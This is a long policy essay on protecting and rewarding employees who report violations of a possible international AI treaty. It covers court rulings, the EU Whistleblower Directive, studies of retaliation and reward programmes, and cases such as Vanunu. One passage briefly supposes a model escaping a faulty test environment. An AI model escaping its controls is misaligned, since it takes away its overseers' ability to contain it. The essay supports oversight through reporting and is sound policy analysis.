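In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a Taiwanese compliance officer at the Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, a German company, had reported suspected kickbacks in sales of medical equipment to China and North Korea. After losing his job, he sued under Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation because Siemens's shares were then listed in New York. The federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case because nothing in the statute showed that Congress meant it to apply abroad, and nearly everything had happened outside the United States. The court held that the stock exchange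 listing was not enough to make the case a domestic one.

Later cases under Sarbanes-Oxley reached the same result. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), an appeals court in Washington rejected the claim of an American lawyer who had worked for Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong. *Daramola v. Oracle* (2024) is the closest to a remote AI worker's situation. A Canadian employed by Oracle's Canadian subsidiary worked from Canada with colleagues at the American company, and reported what he believed was fraud in one of its products. The appeals court that covers California rejected his claims under federal and California law because he worked in Canada.

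These rulings interpret particular statutes, so Congress could pass a new one that applied abroad. Unless it did, a safety tester in Montreal or Hong Kong would depend on local law for protection, even if the model ran in California and managers there ordered the tester's dismissal.

Crossing a state border can have a similar effect. LawAI notes that California's whistleblower law covers only people whose employment contract is under California law. A colleague of Lena's who worked from home in Austin would probably have to rely on Texas law. In 1998, the Texas Supreme Court declined to create a general claim for private employees dismissed for reporting illegal activity. Texas courts recognise a narrow exception for people dismissed for refusing to commit a crime themselves.

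European rules also start from the place of work but are harder for an employer to avoid. An engineer who normally works in Munich keeps the mandatory protections of German law even if the contract names Californian law. In a guide for AI staff, Koivula and Koch write that the Directive also covers someone outside the EU who has an EU employment contract. British courts consider how strong the employee's connection with Britain is, so people working abroad can't be sure they are protected until a tribunal decides. The UK government's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* includes a suggestion to protect them better.

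### How the EU's common minimum fared

The Directive set the same minimum protection for 27 different employment systems. Member states had two years, until 17 December 2021, to adopt it. In January 2022 the European Commission opened proceedings against 24 of them for not adopting it in full.

Germany's whistleblower law took effect in July 2023, more than 18 months late, even though the country is rich and has a strong legal system. The upper house of parliament had blocked the bill that February. The compromise that passed in May halved the maximum fine for retaliation to €50,000 and dropped compensation for non-financial harm such as distress.

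The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, fined member states for the delays. In April 2024 it ordered Poland to pay €7 million plus €40,000 for each further day. On 6 March 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Estonia €500,000 plus €1,500 a day, and Luxembourg €375,000. Germany's fine works out to about €60,000 for each day of delay. That is a substantial penalty for one late law, and no existing AI agreement has a comparable one.

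By July 2025 every member state had adopted a law to implement the Directive, according to Koivula and Koch. But the Commission's 2024 report on implementation had found that several of those laws needed improvement, including in which breaches they covered and how well they protected people from retaliation. The Commission had still not confirmed that all the national laws met the Directive's standards. Koivula and Koch advise anyone considering reporting a breach to take legal advice first, even though the Directive was meant to make the rules clear. They also expected some states to be slow in extending their laws to breaches of the AI Act.

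Some differences are legitimate because the Directive allows them. It requires full compensation and says interim relief should be available, but countries decide in their own laws how to provide both. It also requires effective and dissuasive penalties but sets no amounts, so Germany can have a basic maximum fine of €50,000 for retaliation while Spain can fine a company up to €1 million.

### What a treaty could require without rewriting employment law

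Some of these differences don't need to disappear, because a treaty can require a result and leave the procedure to each state.

A treaty could most easily start with the burden of proof, by requiring courts to presume retaliation when a company harms someone within a year of learning about their report, unless the company proves a separate and sufficient reason. Japan already has nearly this rule for dismissals and discipline, and Germany has a version with no fixed period. At-will employment would remain in the United States, as it has under SB 53. Britain and the United States would have to change their laws most, but only for people who report treaty violations.

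Interim pay would need more negotiation. A workable minimum might be a preliminary hearing within 30 days, followed by up to six months of full pay for anyone whose claim was more likely than not to succeed. An employee earning $300,000 a year would receive at most $150,000. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford that, and the six-month limit would address the complaint about paying salaries for years. Smaller companies might need help from a public fund. A lower threshold would probably attract more weak applications, as Britain's experience suggests, but treaty cases would be a tiny fraction of the claims in any country.

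The treaty should define "full compensation", or each country will apply its existing formula. Compensation should include unvested shares and legal fees. It should not be capped based on average wages, because China's cap of this kind would leave most of an AI engineer's loss unpaid. A separate penalty could be a percentage of the company's revenue. At 1%, a company at SB 53's revenue threshold would face up to $5 million instead of $10,000.

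To protect staff abroad, a treaty could require each state to hold companies based there liable for retaliation anywhere in their corporate group. The Montreal tester could then sue in California if Canadian law gave her less protection. Companies would object to facing two sets of rules for one dismissal, and the clause would have to prevent an employee from being compensated twice. It could also guarantee access to a public court despite an arbitration agreement, and require governments to let a dismissed worker stay in the country until the first ruling.

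The treaty should also set a minimum time for filing claims. Britain allows seven days to apply for interim relief and Germany allows three weeks to challenge a dismissal, which is very little time for someone who has just lost a job and may need a lawyer who understands both employment law and AI. Ninety days would be more realistic for any claim based on a report made under the treaty. Germany's limit is short so that both sides soon know whether a dismissal is final, and Germany could keep that limit for all other dismissals.

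## Whether legal protection leads people to report

A treaty duty to protect employees is worth negotiating over only if protection leads more employees to report and those reports help authorities find more violations. Supporters of a detailed duty tend to take this for granted. People who would settle for a short clause, or none, have to assume that weaker protection would bring in nearly as many reports. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on staff at AI companies, so the evidence comes from workplace safety, financial fraud, laboratory research in Hamburg and the careers of well-known whistleblowers.

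### Thirty people who did report

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, covers 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on each, using interviews and news reports to establish what the person had found, whom they told and what happened to them. Many of the results are ranges because the sources were not always conclusive.

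Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The most common forms were harassment (27% to 37%) and unjust dismissal (20% to 30%), and at least four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of cases. But at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 47% stood to lose social standing. At least 87% had moral motives, and at least a third held a grudge.

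Everyone in the sample eventually reported, so the cases can't show whether protection would persuade people who stay silent. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by examining what colleagues who kept quiet had at stake. The 43% figure may well be too low for employees in general, because people who were too afraid to report at all never became famous whistleblowers.

Famous cases may also exaggerate how common retaliation is. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, cite earlier research that found rates between 6% and 38%. However, NELP (2019), an American workers' rights campaign group, cites a survey of over 4,000 workers in which 43% of those who had complained to their employer or tried to form a union had experienced illegal retaliation. Union organising may provoke employers in ways that a safety report does not, so this figure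 isn't a good guide to AI companies either.

### What happens when dismissal becomes less costly

The clearest evidence that fear of dismissal keeps people quiet comes from unemployment benefits. When a US state raises these benefits, workers lose less money if they are fired, while the law on retaliation stays the same. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in benefits and found that employees then filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The increases also led the regulator to find more violations and impose more penalties, so many of the additional complaints must have had some basis. The effects were concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

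Another version of their paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise the number of complaints by 36.9%. No real law does this. Lena, for example, might wait two years for a trial in California and still lose. The estimate is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on what protection from dismissal alone could achieve in similar workplaces.

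An increase of that size would matter most where people are already fairly willing to report. If 50 people know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, raising that chance by 36.9% increases the probability of at least one report from 64% to 75%. At the highest leak rate Grimes estimated from past secrets, the same increase would raise the probability only from about 1.2% to 1.7% a year.

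*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) studied changes in the law itself, but measured injuries instead of reports. From the 1970s, courts in many US states recognised an exception to at-will employment that came to protect employees who claimed compensation for an injury or reported wrongdoing. One state had a version of the exception in 1970, 15 had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Because states adopted it at different times, Johnson and colleagues could compare changes in injury rates between states with and without the exception.

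Injuries and illnesses fell by 11% to 13% after a state adopted the exception. The fall began within a year and lasted several years. Employers also complied better with safety rules. This is encouraging for supporters of a treaty duty, because protection seems to have made workplaces safer as well as helping the people who complained.

Laws passed by state legislatures had less effect. Those protecting compensation claims did not measurably change injuries, while those protecting whistleblowers may have reduced them somewhat, though the result varied with the method of analysis. The reductions were larger where employers faced heavier penalties, and under the court-made exception an employee could win punitive damages, which can be very large. A treaty that required every country to pass a statute but let each legislature set the penalties might therefore achieve little. California's maximum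 penalty of $10,000 for retaliation looks especially weak.

Johnson and colleagues can't separate the effect of whistleblowing from that of injury claims, which raise an employer's insurance premiums. The exception also worked much better in unionised workplaces, where unions help workers make claims, but few AI researchers have a union.

### More reports but fewer investigations

A report achieves something only if an official acts on it. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment at the University of Hamburg, where they could see every violation, including undetected ones. Field studies rarely have that information.

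In each round, four people played an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a fictitious law and make money at the bystander's expense. The employee knew whether this had happened and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. An investigation cost the prosecutor something but always revealed whether the employer had broken the law. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would earn nothing for that round. Half of the employees were less productive than the available replacement, so the employer had an ordinary business reason to dismiss them.

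In one version of the game, the employer could dismiss anyone. In the other, any report, even a false one, protected the employee from dismissal. Each version had 120 participants, who played 30 rounds.

| | No protection | Any report protects |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported a real violation | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported a real violation | 64% | 89% |
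| Less productive employees who made a report when there was no violation | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who made a report when there was no violation | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were correct | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Violations that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection led employees to report more violations, but false reports rose even more, mostly because less productive employees filed them to keep their jobs. Prosecutors then investigated a smaller share of reports, so detection did not improve. Employers broke the law about as often as before, or possibly more often.

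Mechtenberg and colleagues also ran a version in which employers had no business reason to replace less productive employees. With protection, employees reported over 90% of real violations, compared with about half without it, and employers with less productive staff broke the law in 32% of rounds instead of 50%. So protection can deter violations, though prosecutors again investigated only 65% of reports.

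In another version of the experiment, the employee was protected only if an investigation confirmed the violation. False reports became much rarer, at 19% for less productive employees and 5% for the others, while both groups still reported at least 80% of real violations. But employees in the laboratory knew for certain whether the employer had broken the law, whereas Lena has only logs that may be faulty. If she would lose her protection by being wrong, she would have to be almost certain before she wrote to anyone. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the rule, partly because real whistleblowers can wait years for a court to confirm what they reported.

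Even under this stricter rule, prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports, although 76% of the reports were correct. Without protection, they had investigated 93% of reports, although only 71% were correct. They seem to have trusted protected employees less than the accuracy of their reports justified.

The experiment probably overstates the problem of false reports. The participants were mostly students who earned €21 on average, and an invented report cost them nothing and guaranteed their job. Real laws require reasonable grounds, and Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports outside the laboratory because reporting can damage a person's career. An AI engineer that rival companies want to hire has little reason to invent a violation to keep their job.

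The prosecutors' behaviour is more relevant to a treaty. If a new law tripled the number of reports reaching the EU AI Office's three intake staff, they might examine each one less carefully. A treaty that protects people who report violations should therefore also require states to fund investigators.

### How often retaliation claims succeed

Employees considering reporting may look at what happened to others who relied on the law. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the American law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. These figures leave out private settlements, and some of the claims were surely weak. Still, hearing these odds from a lawyer in 2005 would not have encouraged an employee to report.

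The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, handles the first stage of these claims and of claims under many other federal laws. It resolved 27,921 cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56% of them, according to figures that Mechtenberg and colleagues cite. The other 44% includes settlements and withdrawn claims, so not all of those cases were wins for employees. NELP later found that OSHA had closed, without investigating, half of the retaliation complaints it received during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a 1990 government report that Johnson and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of OSHA's own inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

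SB 53 lets employees go directly to court and puts a heavier burden of proof on the company, so Lena's chances are probably better than these figures suggest. But a few early defeats could still discourage other employees from reporting.

Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes, doubt that regulators will investigate, and worry about retaliation. A ban on retaliation addresses only the last worry. Beri and Baker recommend mandatory training and press releases to make employees aware of the programmes, and public evidence that the office that enforces the law is effective to reduce their doubts. A treaty could easily require companies to tell staff once a year whom they may contact.

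### The case for paying people who report

Even employees who win a retaliation claim usually wait a long time and only get back what they lost. Some supporters of whistleblowing therefore want to pay people for useful reports. Beri and Baker recommend this for AI and take the SEC's programme as their main model.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. It granted 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). It awarded about $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026) and $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024, though two of those 47 shared about $98 million (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year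 2024*, 2024). A few large cases can change the total a great deal, so it gives little idea of what a typical recipient gets. The US derivatives regulator runs a similar programme and recently awarded over $11 million to 14 people, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

There is fairly good evidence that paying people leads more of them to report. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined the frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the SEC or auditors did. In health care, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies do much of their business with the government, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Health care differs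 from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used a better test. They studied appeals court decisions that made lawsuits under the False Claims Act more financially rewarding for whistleblowers. After those decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims, the government would presumably have joined a smaller share.

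The SEC's own numbers are harder to interpret, partly because two individuals sent thousands of its tips. Excluding theirs, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, according to the law firm Carlton Fields, and about 15,000 in 2025, even though the total value of awards fell by about three-quarters that year. Whistleblowers Blog, an advocacy site, reports warnings that people will stop coming forward if the SEC grants fewer awards. Those warnings may still prove right, because the SEC often pays years after a report and potential whistleblowers may be slow to notice a change.

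### False reports, late reports and moral motives

The two prolific senders also illustrate an objection to rewards, which is that they can attract tips that take a lot of staff time to sort. They sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in 2025. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who submits three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people that year. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed, since companies have less reason to obey the law if they expect a penalty anyway. That is right about deterrence, but staff still have to sort the false reports, and critics of the SEC programme say that its 30 to 50 staff are far too few.

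The False Claims Act may attract better reports than an online form because it requires whistleblowers to file a lawsuit, normally with a lawyer who expects to win. An AI programme could get some of the same benefit by paying only for reports that include specific evidence, while still accepting other reports and protecting the people who make them.

Rewards can also give people a reason to wait. Suppose a violation would bring a fine of $10 million today and $50 million in a year. An employee who reported today and received 30% would get $3 million. An employee who waited a year would get $5 million even if the award were cut to 10% for the delay. The SEC can't reduce an eligible award below 10%, so its rules don't fully remove this incentive. The risk that someone else will report first weakens it, and in this example waiting stops being worthwhile once that risk exceeds 40%.

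In 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had delayed unreasonably. At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so their speed is weak evidence of how people behave when waiting could earn them more money. At an AI company, even a year may be too long to wait. A treaty programme should not guarantee a minimum award to people who delay without a good reason.

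The objection about motives is that payment might discourage people who would have reported out of conscience. An engineer who sees reporting as a duty may not want colleagues to think she did it for money. Beri and Baker call the experimental evidence conflicting but conclude that rewards do more good than harm. They cite interviews with 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act and could have received a share of the proceeds. The whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. They had an interest in saying so, but the interviews at least suggest that people can have moral motives even when a reward is possible. Half also reported stress-related health problems, which may be a reason to pay whistleblowers.

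### When a breach brings no fine

If an employee's reward were 10% to 30% of the fine, SB 53's maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation would yield $100,000 to $300,000, at most a year's salary for many AI engineers. A single $1 million penalty would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions above that amount. For a 30% award to match the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million. If the employee thought a report had only a one-in-ten chance of leading to a fine, the fine would have to be about $67 million for the expected award to match that equity.

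Beri and Baker suggest a higher award percentage for AI unless fines are large enough. But the award has to be smaller than the fine, or an employee and a company could agree to break the law, pay the fine and share the difference.

Some of the most useful reports would not lead to a fine. Omar's warning might persuade the company to repair its test environment before a model escaped, and he may not have found any violation. A treaty body might respond to a secret training run by ordering more inspections. In both cases, a reward of 30% of the fine would be zero. This occasionally happens under the SEC's programme too. In 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had saved its staff a great deal of time, but paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

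One alternative is to pay a share of the value of any hardware the authorities confiscate. If inspectors seized 1,000 undeclared chips worth $30,000 each, a 10% award would be $3 million. But if an employee reported banned research on eight chips, the award would be only $24,000, even if the research was more dangerous.

A fixed scale would work better. The treaty could set awards of, for example, $500,000 for exposing a false declaration and $5 million for exposing a secret training run, with more for a report that came in time to prevent the violation. It could also reward a warning like Omar's if an independent expert confirmed the danger. Ten of the larger awards a year would cost $50 million.

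Someone would have to fund these rewards. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by sanctions on violators, which held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. SEC (2026) reports $1.095 billion in monetary orders for the following year. A treaty that rarely led to fines would need contributions from its members instead. Wealthy governments could afford this, but they might refuse to let an international body pay their citizens for information about their own companies. Scher and colleagues had a similar worry when they left rewards out of the MIRI draft's requirements. National programmes that paid people for reporting to their own government would avoid much of this difficulty.

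Fixed awards also don't grow with the stakes. According to the economic theory that Beri and Baker cite, the best reward rises with the violator's expected gain and with what the person reporting stands to lose. Both could be enormous in AI. Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company willing to pay such sums could also pay a few people more to stay quiet than any likely treaty fund could pay them to report.

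### What carries over to AI staff

Unemployment benefits would make little difference to most AI researchers. California has long capped them at $450 a week, about 8% of the weekly pay of someone earning $300,000. The estimate of 36.9% therefore can't be applied directly to AI companies. Still, well-paid engineers may also be more willing to report if the law reduces what they stand to lose. For many AI staff the greatest loss would be their shares, so protecting that equity might encourage them to report, as higher benefits did for other workers.

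AI staff may fear dismissal itself less than being unable to find another job in the industry. If Lena found an equally good job within two months, she would lose about $50,000 in salary, but if she had to work outside the industry for half her salary for five years, she would lose $750,000. Beri and Baker point out that the AI industry is small and close-knit, and other companies might prefer not to hire a known whistleblower. Anti-retaliation law works fairly well against an employer that dismisses someone, but much less well against a rival that never answers an application. The MIRI draft forbids blacklisting, but an applicant would find it very hard to prove.

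The 30 cases suggest this gap is serious. Reporting harmed the careers of at least 43% of the whistleblowers, but at most 30% were unjustly dismissed. So at least four of the 30 suffered career damage without being unjustly dismissed, and reinstatement would not have helped them. An effective anonymous channel might have helped, because other employers can't reject someone for reporting if they don't know who reported.

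Staff who can easily find another job can also resign and say nothing, an option many workers lack. Protection from dismissal does not make reporting more attractive to them than leaving quietly. A reward might, and so might confidence that the authority would act, since an engineer who leaves because she believes a project is dangerous presumably cares whether somebody stops it.

Any law will be hard to evaluate because so few people are involved. Regulators receive thousands of ordinary safety complaints, so researchers can detect an increase of a third. If AI staff reported about one treaty violation a year, officials would need well over a century of records from before the law and another century from after it to detect the same increase reliably. To learn sooner, governments could survey AI staff anonymously every year about whether they know where to report, whether they expect anyone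 to act, and what they think would happen to them afterwards.

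## When the government itself breaks the treaty

Most of the evidence that protection encourages reports comes from people who could turn to a regulator or court with no stake in the violation. Suppose a defence ministry secretly orders Lena's company to train a model above a treaty's limit. The officials who receive her report may answer to the people who gave the order. If the company dismisses her and she sues, the government can ask the court to keep classified documents out of the case, and without them she may be unable to prove her case. Prosecutors could also charge her with revealing state secrets, and a reversed burden of proof in employment law would not help her against that charge.

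*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds it unclear how far existing US law would protect whistleblowers in a government-led project to build AI that matches human abilities. Even staff who used an official channel for dissent might not be protected. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, calls that question "untested". Congress could settle it by naming such channels in the laws that protect federal employees and contractors. That would help much less in a project whose existence is secret than in one the government acknowledges.

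Other treaty members have the most to fear from violations by a government. If a company cheats, its government can stop it, under pressure from other members if necessary. But a government that cheats gains from its rivals' compliance without complying itself, an incentive that *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* describes. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states would be the main violators of an AI agreement. Anti-retaliation law is therefore weakest for the violations that other members most need reported.

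### The asymmetry objection

Suppose an open society and a closed one join the same treaty and pass the same whistleblower law. In the open society, an engineer who learns of a secret government project can find an independent lawyer, a journalist and an opposition legislator. She may still lose her job or go to prison, but other people will probably hear about the project. In the closed society, the ruling party controls the courts, the press and the border, and it can reach the engineer's parents and children. Almost nobody there would report the project, whatever protections the law included.

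The treaty would then expose only one side's violations. If 50 people in each country know about a secret project, and each person in the open society has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report there could be 64%. In the closed society, at the highest leak rate Grimes estimated, it could be only about 1.2%.

A lack of reports would also be stronger evidence of compliance in the open society than in the closed one. Suppose each government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is cheating. After a year without a report from either country, the closed society's government could reasonably lower its estimate to about 8%, while the open society's government could lower its own only to 19.8%.

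A closed government could present its staff's silence as proof of compliance while learning useful information about a rival's research from reports made in an open society. An open government that foresaw this might refuse to sign, or sign and then pressure its own staff to keep quiet. If the open government relied on reports and relaxed its other precautions, it could be less safe than with no treaty.

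A closed state could argue that it faces enough foreign scrutiny without inviting its citizens to add to it. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University, finds that the private groups monitoring nuclear sites are concentrated in the United States and Western Europe. These groups tend to watch countries that their own governments already distrust.

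### Defectors, inspectors and reports about companies

People have exposed secret programmes in closed states. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and revealed that a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat was developing biological weapons on a huge scale. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons, so the programme violated it. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

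But Biopreparat had operated for about 15 years by the time Pasechnik left and, by common estimates, had a staff of 30,000 or more. If he was the first well-informed insider to report it, the chance that any given employee would do so in a given year was roughly two in a million. The chance was higher for someone who understood the programme, since many of the staff knew only their own small part. Still, AI development could change a great deal in 15 years, and that would be too long for other treaty members to wait.

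States could rely more on other methods of verification where employees are unlikely to report violations. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, one of which is whistleblower programmes. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and the other two are interviews and intelligence gathering. The technical layers do not depend on anyone having the courage to report, but they need substantial research before states could trust them. They also work best at data centres that inspectors know about, because no device can monitor a chip that inspectors have never found. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

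To detect secret sites, other governments would have to rely mainly on intelligence services, short-notice inspections and tracking where chips go after they leave the factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request such an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever requested one. An AI treaty could give every member the same number of inspections and let each use them where it had the least information. Even with equal allowances, an open society would presumably use more of its inspections on a closed one.

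The asymmetry objection is weakest when a private company breaks the treaty against its government's wishes. If an American company secretly exceeds a limit that the US government intends to keep, a report to the government helps it enforce its own law. The government loses nothing from that report, even if nobody in a rival country ever reports anything. A closed government may also want to hear about a company that ignores its orders. The asymmetry mainly hurts an open government that cheats, though an honest one could still suffer from false reports or from the exposure of lawful military work. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on reports as the main check on governments, but it does little to justify leaving employees of private companies unprotected.

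### Rotblat's societal verification

Nuclear scientists discussed citizen reporting long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. The Princeton workshop report traces the idea to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the atomic bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for opposing nuclear weapons, developed its best-known version. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that the public would have to help because inspectors and instruments could never be certain of finding the last few hidden bombs.

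Under Rotblat's proposal, a disarmament treaty would require each member to make it both a right and a civic duty, in national law, to report violations to an international authority. Telling that authority about a secret weapons programme would then no longer be treason. Scientists would also keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills and watch for any who changed jobs without explanation or suddenly stopped publishing.

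Outsiders can use that last method even when a country is closed to them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin that the United States was probably working on an atomic bomb. The method would be less useful for AI now, because leading companies already keep much of their research secret.

Rotblat drew on bolder proposals from the Cold War. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted the United Nations to reward people who reported violations and give them and their families asylum. Szilard suggested a tax-free award of $1 million, paid by the accused government and returned if the information proved false. Lewis Bohn, an arms-control analyst, wanted to make it a crime to conceal a violation from the inspectors. Bohn's rule would give a frightened technician a legal reason to speak. But it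 would also let a government prosecute everyone who had known and stayed silent, so few of them would come forward later.

Rotblat's main evidence that people would report their own governments was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. Clear majorities favoured making it a duty to report secret attempts to build nuclear weapons, and at least half in each country said they would do so themselves. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would report, compared with 69% of other respondents. The results show that many people accepted the principle, but they are poor evidence of what people would do, because respondents had no secret to reveal and risked nothing. All six countries were also democracies, so the poll is no answer to the asymmetry objection.

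Rotblat addressed closed states, taking Iraq under Saddam Hussein as the hard case. He argued that if Iraq refused to join a treaty nearly every other state had accepted, the others would assume it wanted a bomb and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory. These would make reporting easier, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

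Two years later, events partly supported this view. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. UN inspectors were already working in Iraq, and the government expected Kamel to talk, so it gave them a large archive it had hidden. One defector can evidently achieve more when inspectors are there to follow up. But Iraq had lost a war and was under heavy sanctions, and no coalition could easily put the United States or China in that position.

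Rotblat's scheme also suits nuclear weapons better than AI. He expected a hidden arsenal to involve many specialists and complex facilities, whereas a small team can do some AI research on a few chips. To prevent hoaxes, he wanted the authority to disregard every anonymous report. That rule would be harmful in an AI treaty, because anonymity may be the only protection for someone reporting a government that controls the courts.

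*Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) urged the states negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons to include a "Rotblat clause". They did not agree to one, even though the nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the talks and the governments taking part had no bombs to hide. Governments with secret AI projects would probably be harder to persuade.

### Mordechai Vanunu

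Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona. The centre laid him off in early 1985, but his trade union helped him get his job back, according to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026). He then secretly photographed the site, resigned in October 1985, and gave the photographs to the *Sunday Times* in London in September 1986. Two nuclear experts spent weeks checking his account, which suggested that Israel had enough plutonium for up to 150 weapons.

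Before the newspaper could publish, an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist lured Vanunu to Rome, where others drugged and abducted him. Israel at first denied to the British authorities that it was holding him. Vanunu told the press what had happened by writing the details on his palm and pressing it against the window of a prison van. A court tried him in secret for treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years, 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement.

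Israel continued to punish him after his release in 2004, barring him from leaving the country, speaking to foreigners without permission, and going near embassies, airports and borders. Human Rights Watch (2004) called this punishment without trial. It accepted that his promises of secrecy might still bind him, but said that if he broke them, Israel should prosecute him again. In 2019 Israel's Supreme Court upheld the restrictions because it feared he would publish more, although his information was over 30 years old. Vanunu wrote in July 2024 that Israel had renewed the restrictions for another year.

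Vanunu's case shows that one technician can reveal a programme that a state has spent decades hiding. It also shows the limits of employment protection. Ordinary labour relations got him his job back at a secret weapons site, but no employment law could have helped him when Israeli agents abducted him in Rome.

The Vanunu case is weaker evidence about treaties. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu did not reveal a breach of it, and he went to a newspaper rather than an inspectorate. According to Mian and colleagues, he told the court that he had wanted to force Israel to acknowledge its weapons and open the programme to inspection. Israel still does neither. Hall writes that informed circles in Britain and the United States already knew about the programme, which suggests that a friendly government may receive a report and do nothing. Israel also holds competitive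 elections and has independent courts, yet it punished Vanunu very severely for revealing a military secret, so the line between open and closed societies is less clear than the asymmetry objection implies.

### Asylum, safe passage and relatives

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to protect people in Vanunu's position. Members would offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their transit. Because the draft counts restricting someone's movement as retaliation, a state that refused to let a whistleblower leave would breach the treaty.

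Existing refugee law would not be enough. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but only if the persecution is for certain reasons, such as race, religion or political opinion. Scher and colleagues think states may need to amend or supplement the convention so that persecution for reporting an AI violation clearly qualifies. The convention also defines a refugee as someone already outside their own country. Norway, Sweden and Ireland turned down Vanunu's asylum applications because he applied from Israel, which would not let him leave. An AI treaty should therefore let people apply at an embassy or at the treaty body's local office, and forbid their government from keeping them away from either.

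States have admitted useful foreigners quickly when they wanted to. A 1949 US law lets the government admit up to 100 people a year, with their immediate families, for national security or intelligence reasons. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. An AI treaty would probably need far fewer places. But these laws served American interests, and a government might hesitate to admit someone who had embarrassed an ally.

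Travel documents are useful only if border guards respect them. The accused government controls its own airports, so most people would have to leave on an ordinary trip and report from abroad, as Pasechnik did. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors hold interviews in neutral places with guarantees of asylum and safety, which would give an engineer a lawful reason to travel. A closed state could respond by sending only people whose families stayed behind.

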